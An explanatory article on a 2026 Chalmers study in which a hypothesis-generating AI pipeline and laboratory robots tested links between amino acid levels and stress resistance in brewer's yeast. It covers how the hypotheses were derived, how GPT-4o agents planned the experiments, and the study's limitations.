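# What the Chalmers AI scientist found about yeast metabolism

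## What did the Chalmers researchers report, and what must a reader know to follow it?

In 2026 researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, reported findings about brewer's yeast obtained with an artificial intelligence (AI) system linked to laboratory robots. The system derived 1,933 hypotheses from a database of earlier yeast research and a set of chemical measurements. Each links the level of an amino acid inside the cell to one of the cell's traits, most often its resistance to a harmful substance. The researchers evaluated nine of the hypotheses, eight with new experiments and one with data they already had (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, 2026).

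Several experiments showed an interaction, meaning that two substances together had a different effect than expected from their separate effects. Arginine, an amino acid, made caffeine more harmful to the yeast. Glutamate made spermine, a small nitrogen-rich molecule that cells also produce, more harmful. Lysine protected the cells against a very strong sugar solution, although the system had predicted the opposite. Aminoadipate, an amino acid that yeast makes on the way to lysine but does not build into proteins, partly relieved the harm done by formic acid. The system derived the aminoadipate hypothesis from the results of an earlier experiment, so it was not among the original 1,933.

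### From preprint to announcement

*Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, the first version of the work, appeared in June 2025 as a preprint, a manuscript posted before journal review. The abstract named one biological finding, "antagonistic effects between glutamate and spermine", and did not mention aminoadipate. It presented the use of chemical measurements to refine a hypothesis only as a proof of concept.

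Later that year, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2025) released a revised preprint under a new title, *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge*. Its abstract named aminoadipate and formic acid alongside glutamate and spermine. Chalmers last updated its record of this version on 31 October 2025, so the aminoadipate result was public by then, almost a year before the press reported on the study. The researchers also changed their description of the older finding to synergistic growth inhibition, meaning that glutamate and spermine together slow yeast growth more than their separate effects would.

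The paper is in volume 23, issue 240 of the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. The authors submitted it on 12 January 2026 and sent in a revision on 4 April, after peer review, according to the publication list at the front of Gower's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (2026). The acceptance date is 15 May 2026 in the published article but 8 May in Gower's list.

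Chalmers announced the study on 30 September 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) described how the system works and what such systems might do for research, but named none of the nutrients or harmful substances in the experiments. Evertiq covered the study on 1 October in *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026), Swedish for "Chalmers AI robot can do research entirely by itself", and Euronews followed on 2 October with *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026). Brunnsåker and colleagues are more reserved in the paper, where they write that the workflow is not fully automated.

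### The researchers and their robots

The paper has seven authors. Daniel Brunnsåker, a doctoral student at Chalmers when the work began, did the most work. In the doctoral thesis *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing*, which includes an early version of the paper, Brunnsåker (2025) reports writing most of the code and most of the paper, and designing and running the experiments. Alexander Gower helped design the system, including its software agents, and worked on its databases. Prajakta Naval and Erik Bjurström worked on the experiments, and Filip Kronström worked on software. Ievgeniia Tiukova and Ross King supervised. King, the senior author, has posts at Chalmers, the University of Gothenburg and the University of Cambridge, and Tiukova is also affiliated with the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm.

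King had built two earlier "robot scientists". Adam, which King and coworkers described in 2004 and 2009, studied what individual yeast genes do. Its software stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses as statements in formal logic, selected experiments that could distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve followed in 2015 and searched for drugs, with an emphasis on efficient screening. It used each round of results to choose which compounds to test next. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way and traces today's self-driving laboratories to Eve. Both claims come from the machines' inventor. Like Adam's work, the new study examines yeast and uses hypotheses written in logic. It uses Eve's robots to grow and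 measure the cultures. The main addition is a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, which plans the experiments and writes them in a machine-readable form.

### Why yeast?

Brewer's yeast and baker's yeast are the same species, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a single-celled fungus. Like animals and plants, it is a eukaryote, an organism whose cells have a nucleus. Much of its basic machinery, including the control of cell division and the central pathways of metabolism, resembles that of human cells. It is also cheap, hardy, fast-growing and easy to alter genetically. For these reasons biologists use it as a model organism, a species they study closely to learn about others. In 1996 it became the first eukaryote with a fully sequenced genome. Companies use it to make drugs, food additives and biofuels as well as bread and beer.

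Yeast has been studied for decades and is among the best-documented organisms, yet most possible combinations of its genes and growing conditions remain untested. It has about 6,000 genes, and Brunnsåker calculates that testing every pair would take about 18 million experiments, even without varying food or temperature. Yeast therefore suits a system that searches old data for new questions.

### Amino acids and the minimal medium

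A metabolite is a small molecule that a cell makes, uses or breaks down, such as a sugar, alcohol, a vitamin or an amino acid. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and all 1,933 hypotheses concern amino acids from this set. Cells also convert one amino acid into another, use amino acids to store nitrogen and adjust their growth to how much of them they have. A change in the level of one amino acid can therefore affect more than protein production, and the compound that causes an effect may not be the one the experimenter added.

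Metabolomics is the measurement of many metabolites at once. The Chalmers group did this by mass spectrometry, which turns molecules into charged particles and separates them by their mass-to-charge ratio. Brunnsåker writes that metabolite levels are usually thought to reflect a cell's visible condition more closely than the other large-scale measurements biologists make on cells. The levels are also unstable, and can shift just because a sample leaves the incubator.

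Most of the experiments depend on yeast's ability to live without amino acids in its food. The researchers grew it in a minimal medium, a liquid that contains little beyond what the cells need. They used a standard yeast mixture with 2% glucose, which supplies carbon and energy, and ammonium sulphate, which supplies nitrogen. The cells have to make all twenty amino acids themselves from these simple ingredients. The researchers also added ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills bacteria but not yeast.

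In a rich broth, the yeast would already be taking up a mixture of amino acids, so a little extra arginine might make no difference. In the minimal medium, the only arginine the cells can get from outside at the start is what the robot adds. An added compound like this is called a supplement, even if it does not benefit the yeast; arginine alone slightly reduced growth. Adding a supplement to the liquid does not guarantee a higher level inside the cells, since they may take up little of it or quickly convert it into something else. The researchers therefore also measured its accumulation, the rise in the amount of the compound inside the cells.

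### Deletion strains and resistance

The hypotheses came from a different kind of experiment, which uses deletion strains. A deletion strain is a yeast strain from which researchers have removed one known gene. Large collections of these strains cover most known yeast genes. If a strain grows poorly on a sugar, the missing gene probably helps yeast use that sugar.

Brunnsåker compares the method to learning how a car works by taking out one part at a time and trying to drive it. A car without a radiator may run well enough on a cool day but fail on a hot one, and similarly the loss of a gene may go unnoticed until the cell is under stress. Losing one gene can also hide the effect of losing another. Yeast that lacks the gene GAL3 grows very badly on the sugar galactose, but removing GAL80 as well restores growth, even though removing GAL80 alone has little or no effect.

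A stressor is a substance or condition that slows growth. The stressors in the nine hypotheses are caffeine, spermine, lithium, three organic acids (formic, acetic and lactic) and a 30% sucrose solution, which harms cells by drawing water out of them. Resistance is how well yeast keeps growing despite a stressor, relative to some comparison. In the databases behind the hypotheses, "decreased resistance to lithium" means that a deletion strain copes worse with lithium than ordinary yeast does. The Chalmers experiments change the food and keep the genes the same, so the comparison is between stressed yeast with the supplement and stressed yeast without it.

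The researchers used a single reference strain for these tests. It is also a deletion strain, because it lacks HO, a gene that yeast uses to switch between its two mating types. The loss is otherwise thought to be harmless, so the strain can stand in for normal yeast. It comes from a collection of strains that can make all their own amino acids, unlike many common laboratory strains, which would not grow in this medium.

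A pattern found in deletion strains may not carry over to the reference strain, because a missing gene can change an amino acid level and a resistance independently. For example, even if strains with little arginine tend to be sensitive to lithium, extra arginine may not protect a normal cell from lithium. When the researchers tried adding arginine, it had little effect.

### Growth curves and the area under them

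The researchers measured how well the yeast grew by how cloudy each culture became. A plate reader shines light with a wavelength of 600 nanometres through each well, a small hollow in a plastic plate, and records how much does not pass through, which gives the optical density. More cells scatter more light, so the optical density rises as the culture grows. This measure of growth is indirect, because dead cells also scatter light and a change in cell size can alter the reading.

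Readings plotted against time give a growth curve. A typical curve starts almost flat while the cells adjust to the medium, climbs steeply as they divide, and levels off when food runs short. A stressor can lengthen the flat stretch, make the climb less steep, or lower the level at which growth stops, and it often does more than one of these. The Chalmers cultures grew for 20 hours.

The area under the growth curve (AUC) condenses all this into one number. Before calculating it, the software subtracts the background, which it estimates from the three nearest wells without yeast, and smooths the curve. It also discards wells that differ too much from the rest in their AUC, their final density or the total up-and-down movement of their curve. It then cuts the area into thin vertical strips, one between each pair of neighbouring readings. A strip between times t₁ and t₂, with densities y₁ and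 y₂, has the area

(t₂ − t₁) × (y₁ + y₂) / 2

and the AUC is the sum of the strips. Take an invented culture with readings of 0.1 at the start, 0.5 after 10 hours and 1.1 after 20 hours. The first strip has an area of 10 × 0.6 / 2 = 3 and the second an area of 10 × 1.6 / 2 = 8, which makes an AUC of 11. (A real curve has many more readings.)

The researchers report most effects as percentage changes in AUC. For instance, caffeine at 5 millimoles per litre (mM) lowered the AUC by 53.4%, and lithium chloride at 100 mM by 84.6%, so the lithium cultures had far less growth left for any supplement to change.

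AUC suits an automated laboratory because it covers the whole run, so nobody has to decide where one phase of growth ends and the next begins, but different curves can have the same area. A second invented culture, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.7 at the same three times, also has an AUC of 11, although it started growing late and ended much denser than the first. When a supplement raises the AUC of stressed yeast, a reader cannot tell from the AUC alone whether the cells began to divide sooner, divided faster or reached a higher final density.

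## Where did the 1,933 hypotheses come from?

The researchers derived the hypotheses by computer from existing data, before the robots grew any cultures. They combined records of deletion strains' traits, from public databases, with another research group's measurements, published in 2016, of the amino acids inside the same strains' cells. They searched the records for traits that recur across strains, then fitted a statistical model to find which of these traits go with a high or low level of an amino acid. Each link that remained in the model counts as one hypothesis.

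### The database of facts

The trait records come from the Saccharomyces Genome Database, a curated public collection of findings about yeast genes. An entry generally has four parts: the type of mutant, the trait, a qualifier such as "increased" or "decreased", and the type of experiment. All entries use one controlled vocabulary, the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology, so a given defect has the same name whichever laboratory found it. (Ascomycetes are the group of fungi to which yeast belongs.)

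Three other sources add chemical information. ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) gives small molecules standard identifiers and arranges them in a hierarchy. Spermine, for example, is classified as an organic amino compound. STITCH lists interactions between proteins and chemicals. Yeast9, a community-maintained model of yeast metabolism, links genes to the reactions their enzymes carry out.

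Brunnsåker and colleagues downloaded these data on 9 December 2024. They kept only traits that their own laboratory could work with, such as resistance to chemicals, sensitivity to the environment and the accumulation of compounds. They also restricted the records to strains that lack a single gene and to findings from systematic sets of mutants. The resulting database held about 60,000 facts.

The restriction to systematic sets matters because the later steps treat a missing record as the absence of a trait. For example, a strain with no record of poor lithium resistance counts as lacking that trait, even if nobody tested it. In a systematic screen, a laboratory tests a whole collection of strains in the same way, so a missing record is more likely to mean a normal result.

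The researchers wrote the facts in Datalog, a language for stating facts and rules in formal logic. Each fact relates named things, such as a strain, a qualifier and a chemical. A search can follow shared names from one fact to another, for instance from a strain to its missing gene and then to the reactions that depend on that gene.

### How the search found 735 logic programs

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that finds rules in a database of this kind. In the standard form, which Brunnsåker sets out in the thesis, the software starts with background knowledge B and a set of positive examples E⁺, and searches for a rule h such that

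B ∧ h ⊨ E⁺

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "logically entails", so the examples must follow from the background knowledge and the rule together. They must not follow from the background knowledge alone, or the rule would be redundant. The rule also must not contradict the background knowledge or entail any negative examples.

The yeast study used a looser version. The researchers treated the deletion strains as positive examples and searched for descriptions that fit many of them, but not necessarily all. They ran this search in Aleph, an established ILP program, using a simplified form of a method called WARMR.

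WARMR works level by level, from general descriptions to specific ones. It might begin with all strains that have decreased resistance to some chemical, then specify at the next level that the chemical is lithium, and at the level after that add the concentration. At each level it counts the strains that still fit and discards descriptions that cover too few. It never has to return to a discarded description, because adding a condition can't bring more strains into the group. The researchers also specified in advance which relations a description could contain, so that the descriptions would resemble ordinary biological hypotheses and their equipment could test them.

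The researchers started the search from the 25 genes with the most recorded traits. Aleph built the most specific description it could from these genes' records, then generalised it. A trait recorded for none of the 25 genes was therefore unlikely to enter a rule, however many other strains showed it.

The group had used the same approach in *Interpreting protein abundance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae through relational learning* (Brunnsåker, Kronström and colleagues, 2024), which predicted the levels of 2,292 proteins in deletion strains from rules of this type. That study left out dose-dependent traits, including resistance to chemicals. In the new study, such resistance is part of the most common type of hypothesis.

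The search produced 735 logic programs, of which 390 mapped uniquely to deletion strains with amino acid measurements. Two programs can differ in wording and still cover exactly the same strains. For example, if every record of poor lithium resistance came from one screen at one concentration, a program that mentions the concentration would cover the same strains as one that omits it, and no statistical method could tell them apart. In such cases the researchers kept the most detailed program, which they chose using a vocabulary in which each term had a score. A program may therefore name a concentration because of this preference for detail, even if the effect is not specific to that dose. Of the eight evaluated hypotheses that came from the search, only the lithium and sucrose ones name a concentration.

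A logic program by itself only describes a group of strains. Brunnsåker notes that it has no testable implication until it is linked to something measurable.

### The amino acid measurements

The measurements came from Mülleder, Calvani and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome*. They grew 4,913 deletion strains in a minimal medium without amino acids, collected the cells during exponential growth, extracted their contents with hot ethanol and measured the amino acids by mass spectrometry. This gave usable profiles for 4,678 strains, covering 19 of the 20 amino acids. They left out cysteine, which oxidises quickly.

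Mülleder and colleagues found that deleting a gene significantly altered the amino acid profile in 1,519 cases, or 32%. Arginine levels varied most from strain to strain, with a standard deviation equal to 34% of the average, compared with about 6% for valine, threonine and isoleucine.

Growth rate correlated only weakly with the level of any amino acid (a coefficient below 0.15), although several of the slowest strains did have altered profiles. This gives some reassurance that the links between stress resistance and amino acid levels don't merely reflect the poor health of sickly strains, which might grow slowly, resist stressors badly and have unusual amino acid levels all at once.

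The group added no stressor when making these genome-wide measurements. A strain's arginine level and its resistance to lithium therefore come from separate experiments, usually in different laboratories and perhaps in different media. A rule that joins them relates the arginine level of unstressed cells to how the same strain behaves under stress.

### How elastic net regression selected the links

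To bring the two kinds of data together, the researchers turned each logic program into a yes/no feature. The result is a table with 4,678 rows, one for each strain, and 390 columns, one for each program. A cell contains 1 if the program covers the strain and 0 if it does not. For each amino acid they then fitted a linear model, which predicts the level ŷ in strain j as

ŷⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ₁ + β₂xⱼ₂ + … + β₃₉₀xⱼ₃₉₀

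Each x is a 1 or a 0 from the table, and the fitting procedure finds each coefficient β. A coefficient of −0.2 for "poor lithium resistance" in the arginine model would mean that the predicted arginine level is 0.2 units lower in strains with this trait than in strains that match them on all the other programs.

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the prediction errors as small as possible. With real data it would give almost every program a coefficient at least slightly different from zero, and nearly every pair of program and amino acid would become a "hypothesis". The researchers used elastic net regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. In its usual form it minimises

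(1/2n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² + λ [ α Σᵢ |βᵢ| + ((1 − α)/2) Σᵢ βᵢ² ]

where n is the number of strains and yⱼ the measured level. The part before the plus sign is the prediction error and the rest is the penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between its absolute values and its squares.

The absolute values are what produce zeros. If a coefficient moves away from zero by a tiny amount b, this part of the penalty rises by λαb, and the squared part hardly changes. If the prediction error falls by less than λαb, the move is not worth making and the coefficient stays at exactly zero. The calculation is simple for a model with a single feature, when both the feature and the amino acid level have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let c be the correlation between them. If c lies between −λα and λα, the coefficient is zero. If c is larger than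 λα, the coefficient is

β = (c − λα) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

With invented settings of λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the threshold λα is 0.05. A correlation of 0.03 then gives a coefficient of zero, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 0.21 / 1.05 = 0.20.

When several programs cover nearly the same strains, the squared part of the penalty tends to spread the weight among them. Without it, the method tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and set the others' coefficients to zero. Spreading the weight makes the model more stable, but it also means that one underlying pattern can yield several non-zero coefficients, and so several hypotheses.

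The researchers fitted each model ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the strains each time, and averaged the coefficients. They removed the programs whose average coefficient was zero. The average is zero only if all ten coefficients are zero or they cancel out exactly, so by the procedure they describe, a link could survive because of a single fit.

They also checked how well each model predicted the strains left out of the fitting. They used R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared prediction errors to the squared errors from always guessing the average. A negative R² means that guessing the average works better than the model, and the researchers dropped every amino acid with a negative value. This requirement was lenient, since a model only had to do no worse than guessing the average. Sixteen amino acids remained. Glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan are missing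 from the list in Brunnsåker's thesis.

With 390 logic programs and 16 amino acids, there were 390 × 16 = 6,240 possible links. Of these, 1,933 (about 31%) had a non-zero coefficient. That is an average of 121 hypotheses per amino acid and about five per logic program. The sign of the coefficient gives the direction of the link. To express strength, the researchers scaled the coefficients so that the largest had a size of 1. The resulting weights rank the links but no longer show how much an amino acid level differs.

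A coefficient of zero can mean that a trait and an amino acid are unrelated, that the link between them is weak, or that another program already accounts for it. The system chose its negative controls from the amino acids with zero coefficients, so some of these controls may still be linked to the trait.

### The lithium rule, from symbols to a prediction

One of the 1,933 hypotheses links arginine to lithium. Its parts are as follows.

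| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| − Arginine | The level of arginine inside the cells tends to be lower |
| Cells(A) | in any strain A that meets all the conditions below: |
| ExhibitsPhenotype(A, Decreased Resistance, B, C) | strain A has decreased resistance to B under condition C, |
| CompoundName(B, Lithium(+1)) | B is the lithium ion, |
| Condition(C, Treatment: 0.1M Lithium Chloride) | and C is treatment with lithium chloride at 0.1 moles per litre. |

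ILP supplied everything from "Cells(A)" down, and the regression supplied "− Arginine". The hypothesis is that deletion strains that cope badly with this dose of lithium chloride tend to contain less arginine.

So far this is a correlation across mutants. To get a hypothesis, the researchers read it as cause and effect, with less arginine leading to less resistance. The regression does not support this direction over any other, and it was fitted the opposite way, with the trait predicting the amino acid level. Brunnsåker and colleagues define the arrow between the two halves of a hypothesis causally: if someone intervenes to bring about the state on the left, the state on the right will follow, and without the intervention it will not.

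The robots can easily add arginine to the medium, but they cannot easily lower its level inside a normal cell. The researchers therefore tested the reverse statement, that more arginine leads to more resistance. This does not follow logically from the original, just as a plant that wilts without water will not necessarily thrive on twice as much. The inference holds only if the relation is linear, so that raising arginine has the opposite effect of lowering it by the same amount. The researchers reversed the caffeine hypothesis and one about glutamine and acetic acid in the same way.

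The laboratory tested the prediction that feeding arginine to yeast would restore its resistance to lithium. This prediction assumes that the arginine level itself affects resistance, which adds to the earlier doubts about uptake and about whether a pattern seen in mutants holds in normal cells.

The main alternative explanation is a common cause. Mülleder and colleagues found that genes for transport within the cell have some of the strongest effects on amino acid levels. They also found that arginine, histidine and lysine, which cells keep mainly in the same storage compartment, rise and fall together. If a deletion damages this compartment, and the cell also needs it to deal with lithium, the strain would have little arginine and poor resistance, but extra arginine would not restore resistance. The missing gene might not even be responsible, because deletions often lead to further mutations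 elsewhere in the genome.

Lithium itself probably did not lower the arginine, since the cells in the 2016 measurements had not been exposed to it. But a common cause is still possible, and only an experiment that changes arginine directly can distinguish it from a real effect.

### What the number 1,933 means

The LLM took no part in deriving the hypotheses. A project poster by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, shows the order of the steps: the database, the pattern search, the regression, and then the LLM's work on the experiments. The abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation* explains why the work was divided this way. Hypotheses from explicit logic and mathematics give the LLM a framework to reason around, which is meant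 to reduce the number of false statements it makes up.

Brunnsåker and colleagues call the 1,933 hypotheses "independent". They are separate in that each could have its own experiment, but many of them share a logic program. For example, two of the nine evaluated hypotheses are that more glutamate lowers resistance to formic acid and that more proline does so. Both come from the program that covers strains with decreased resistance to formic acid.

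A figure in Brunnsåker's thesis maps this overlap for all sixteen amino acids. For each pair, a pie chart shows what fraction of one amino acid's logic programs are also linked to the other. It also separates the shared programs by whether their two coefficients are both positive, both negative or opposite in sign. The fraction depends on which amino acid's programs are counted as the total. If one amino acid had 200 programs, another had 50, and they shared 40, the overlap would be 20% for the first and 80% for the second.

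The biology makes some overlap likely. Mülleder and colleagues found correlated levels for arginine, histidine and lysine, for glutamine and glutamate, and for amino acids that cells make from a common precursor. If two amino acids' levels rise and fall together, a trait that correlates with one will often correlate with the other. An experiment with only one of them may find or miss the real cause largely by luck. Programs with opposite signs are more useful here because they predict that two amino acids will affect resistance in opposite directions.

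Elastic net regression keeps a link if it improves the balance between error and penalty, so 1,933 is not a count of statistically significant results. A heavier penalty would have left fewer hypotheses from the same data. The 2024 protein study gives a rough idea of how much such rules can explain. Using a more flexible type of model, Brunnsåker and colleagues accounted for about a third of the variation in the best-predicted protein and much less in most others. They warned readers not to infer causes from the predictions alone.

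Some of the hypotheses may also be circular. The database includes records of compounds that accumulate in deletion strains, and some of these records may come from the 2016 amino acid measurements. A rule built on such a record would predict a measurement from a copy of itself. In the protein study, the group removed facts that came directly from the data they wanted to predict. Rules about resistance, which include all the tested ones, do not have this problem.

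Finally, the method uses the levels of compounds and ignores flux, the rate at which a cell makes a compound and uses it up. The level of arginine can rise because the cell makes more of it or because it uses less. The two may affect resistance differently, but the regression treats them alike. It also assumes that effects are linear, so that each further unit of an amino acid matters as much as the last. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. They suggest that flux measurements and non-linear models could help, though the resulting hypotheses might be harder to interpret.

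## How were hypotheses chosen and tested, and how much did people do?

The laboratory could not test all 1,933 hypotheses, so Brunnsåker and colleagues restricted the experiments to the most common type, in which an amino acid affects yeast's resistance to a stressor. They write that the system then selected, for each amino acid, the hypothesis with the highest weight in the regression.

### Why only five amino acids?

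This rule would give sixteen hypotheses, one for each amino acid. The researchers studied only five amino acids: arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline. The rule would give five hypotheses for these, but the researchers ran seven experiments because they tested two hypotheses about arginine and two about glutamate. (Proline also appears twice, but they used stored data for its second hypothesis.) Two hypotheses about the same amino acid can both rank first only if their weights tie. The pairs also can't be the strongest positive link and the strongest negative one, because both arginine links are negative and both glutamate links are positive.

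The article does not explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the researchers passed over hypotheses their laboratory could not test. The robots used a library of prepared stock solutions, which held only compounds that the laboratory had and could dissolve in water. The researchers chose aminoadipate for the follow-up experiment because it was the highest-ranked compound they had locally. Safety may also have mattered. In a related yeast study, which Brunnsåker summarises in the thesis, the group skipped some highly ranked candidates because the compounds were dangerous, for instance carcinogenic.

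A shortage of amino acids cannot be the whole explanation. The laboratory had alanine, leucine and valine, which it used as negative controls, but the researchers tested no hypotheses about them. Perhaps the best hypotheses about these amino acids involved stressors the laboratory could not use, or perhaps the researchers simply stopped after seven experiments.

The thesis suggests that the LLM may also have influenced the selection. Brunnsåker describes an ideal in which a system picks the experiment with the most expected information for its cost. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one. Take an invented experiment with two equally likely outcomes, which yields 1 bit. If one outcome has a probability of 90%, the expected yield falls to

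−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

and the first experiment is the better choice even at twice the cost. Brunnsåker considered the yeast study too small to need such calculations. It took account of information and cost only "softly", through prompts that asked the LLM for the hypothesis likely to be most informative. In the journal article, by contrast, the LLM chooses only among plans for a hypothesis that the system has already selected.

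The eight evaluated hypotheses from the original pool are about 0.4% of it, and the researchers did not choose them at random. The share of the eight that held up is therefore a poor guide to the other 1,925.

### The nine hypotheses and their controls

The follow-up experiment on aminoadipate also produced the data for the ninth hypothesis. The table uses the article's numbering and gives each prediction as the researchers tested it.

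| No. | Prediction | Negative control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine lowers resistance to caffeine | Alanine | New experiment |
| 2 | Glutamate lowers resistance to spermine | Alanine | New experiment |
| 3 | Glutamate lowers resistance to formic acid | Alanine | New experiment |
| 4 | Glutamine raises resistance to acetic acid | Leucine | New experiment |
| 5 | Lysine lowers resistance to 30% sucrose | Valine | New experiment |
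| 6 | Arginine raises resistance to lithium | Alanine | New experiment |
| 7 | Proline raises resistance to lactic acid | Alanine | New experiment |
| 8 | Aminoadipate raises resistance to formic acid | Proline | Follow-up experiment |
| 9 | Proline lowers resistance to formic acid | None | Stored data from no. 8 |

The negative control shows whether an effect is specific to the supplement or would also occur with another amino acid. Software picked each control from the amino acids whose coefficient for the trait was zero.

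The aminoadipate experiment was an exception. Its hypothesis did not come from the regression on deletion strains, which covered only amino acids used in proteins, so there was no list of zero coefficients from which to pick a control. The control was proline, which the regression had linked to poor formic acid resistance (the ninth hypothesis), so the usual rule would have excluded it as a control for an experiment with formic acid.

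### From a logic program to an experimental plan

The caffeine experiment shows how a hypothesis led to a test on a plate of yeast. The regression had linked increased caffeine resistance with low arginine.

The researchers had already settled much of the design. Gower explains that they began with the laboratory hardware, the least flexible part of the system, then worked out which experiments it could run and what form a hypothesis could therefore take. In an early project poster by Brunnsåker and colleagues, the laboratory's capabilities likewise limit the hypotheses, the available hardware limits the designs, and the control software determines the format of the final protocol. The researchers also restricted the LLM to experiments that raise the level of an amino acid, so they had to reverse the caffeine hypothesis.

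Three LLM agents, each an LLM with instructions for one task, then prepared the experiment. The first received a standard prompt with background information, laboratory protocols and the limits of the equipment. It returned an explanation of the hypothesis and a basic plan to test it. The explanation could be vague. In an example from Gower's thesis, the agent wrote that low arginine protects cells from caffeine through "altered metabolic pathways that enhance stress response mechanisms", which would fit almost any form of resistance.

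To make the process more robust, the system generated several versions of the explanation and plan from the same prompt. The second agent picked one based on relevance to yeast physiology, safety and how closely it followed the prompt. A person then reviewed the chosen plan for safety.

The third agent saved the plan as a file in JSON, a text format with named fields, so that other programs could look up the supplement, the stressor and their concentrations. Software checked the file against the original prompt and hypothesis. If the file failed any check, the agent rewrote it, up to three times. Gower reports that the LLM worked more reliably when the researchers split the work among agents this way.

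The resulting caffeine experiment had eight groups of cultures, four without caffeine and four with 5 mM. Within each set of four, one group had no supplement, one had 0.1 mM arginine, one had 5 mM arginine and one had 5 mM alanine as the negative control. Gower gives the most specific version of the prediction, which is that over 20 hours, yeast with 5 mM each of caffeine and arginine should have a smaller AUC than yeast with caffeine alone.

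### How much depended on the LLM?

The model was OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It explained each hypothesis, wrote and compared the plans, and translated the chosen plan for the robots. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules could have replaced it in some of these steps, although experts would have needed time to write and test them. The model also suggested biological mechanisms, but the researchers made little use of these.

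The two doctoral theses differ on how much it matters that LLMs sometimes invent facts. Gower argues that this need not be a problem when choosing experiments, because the yeast data will show whether a hypothesis holds. Brunnsåker worries more about the experimental plans. An LLM may misread the context or propose an experiment that is correct in form but makes no scientific sense, so people need to check its output. Both points are sound, but they apply to different errors. Testing on yeast can show that an invented mechanism is false, but a badly chosen dose can make the test uninformative, and the data may not reveal that the dose was at fault.

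When the researchers tried hypotheses that combined several conditions, the LLMs sometimes confused the direction of an effect or misunderstood how the conditions fitted together. All nine evaluated hypotheses are simpler, with one supplement and one stressor each.

GPT-4o was two years old when Chalmers announced the study, so the results do not show what the models of 2026 can do in a laboratory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) gives some idea of the progress. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory, searched for cheaper recipes for making protein with material from *E. coli* bacteria instead of living cells. It cut the cost of a standard test protein to $422 per gram, 40% below a recent record of $698. However, improving a recipe towards one measurable target is a different task from testing a biological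 hypothesis, so these results do not show which system is better.

### Twenty hours in Eve

Software used the JSON file to work out which wells of the plate should hold which mixture. Wells in different positions can behave differently, for instance if those at the edge lose more water. If all the caffeine cultures stood at the edge, an effect of position could look like an effect of caffeine. The system used PLAID, a program that designs plate layouts to reduce this problem. The system then calculated how much of each stock solution to draw up and where to dispense it, and a pipetting robot filled the plate.

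Each hypothesis had its own plate, with up to ten separate cultures per group. All the cultures were the reference strain without the HO gene. They grew in the minimal medium unless a plan specified otherwise. The system also generated the script that ran Eve, the robotic laboratory, including the run length and plate reader settings. Eve grew the yeast for 20 hours and recorded its optical density throughout.

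After the last reading, Eve prepared the cells for chemical analysis. A robot mixed the samples with an equal volume of methanol at −80 °C. This step, called quenching, stops the cells' chemical reactions before the metabolite levels can change much. A centrifuge spun the cells to the bottom, and the liquid was discarded. To extract the metabolites, a second robot added boiling 80% ethanol, shook the plate for two minutes on a block at 100 °C, and pressed the liquid through a fine filter.

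The filtered extract went to an ion-mobility mass spectrometer, which sends charged molecules through a gas before measuring their mass-to-charge ratio. Compact molecules pass through the gas faster than bulky ones of the same mass and charge, so the software can use two properties to identify each compound. AutonoMS, a program the group had developed earlier, controlled the measurements and processed the results.

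Instruments can drift during a long series of measurements, so the system randomised the order of the samples to keep drift from favouring one group. It also measured identical reference samples at regular intervals so the software could correct for drift, and ran pure solvent between blocks to detect traces left by earlier samples.

The study produced 976 measurements, including 336 of reference samples. The remaining 640 fit eight experiments, each with eight groups of ten cultures. The 64 groups covered 52 different combinations of nutrients and stressors, because some groups, such as untreated yeast, appeared on more than one plate.

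Brunnsåker and colleagues measured the cells' chemistry only at the end of the run. By then, some cultures may have used up their glucose and stopped growing, while heavily stressed ones may still have been dividing. The researchers can therefore tell whether arginine was higher after 20 hours, but not whether it was higher when caffeine began to slow growth. The measurements behind the original hypotheses came from cells in the middle of rapid growth, so the two sets of amino acid levels are harder to compare.

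### How the database recorded each step

The system stored the hypotheses, the plans, the results and every exchange with the LLM in a graph database, which represents facts as links between named items. A researcher who doubts a result can follow these links from the growth data back to the protocol, the prompt and the logic program.

The existing vocabulary for yeast traits was too narrow because it describes how a mutant differs from normal yeast, whereas the Chalmers experiments compared cultures of the same strain in different media. The researchers therefore added the concept of an "organism state", a set of genetic and observable features at a particular time. In the original caffeine hypothesis, a relation called "implies" connects a state in which the cells contain less arginine than in a reference state to one in which they resist caffeine better.

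The journal article defines this relation as causal, whereas Gower's thesis defines it to mean only that anyone who observes the first state will observe the second later. Two states with a common cause could meet the thesis's definition but not the article's, so anyone who reuses the database needs to know which one applies. Under either definition, the researchers use statistical analysis of the growth curves, not the database, to decide whether a hypothesis is true.

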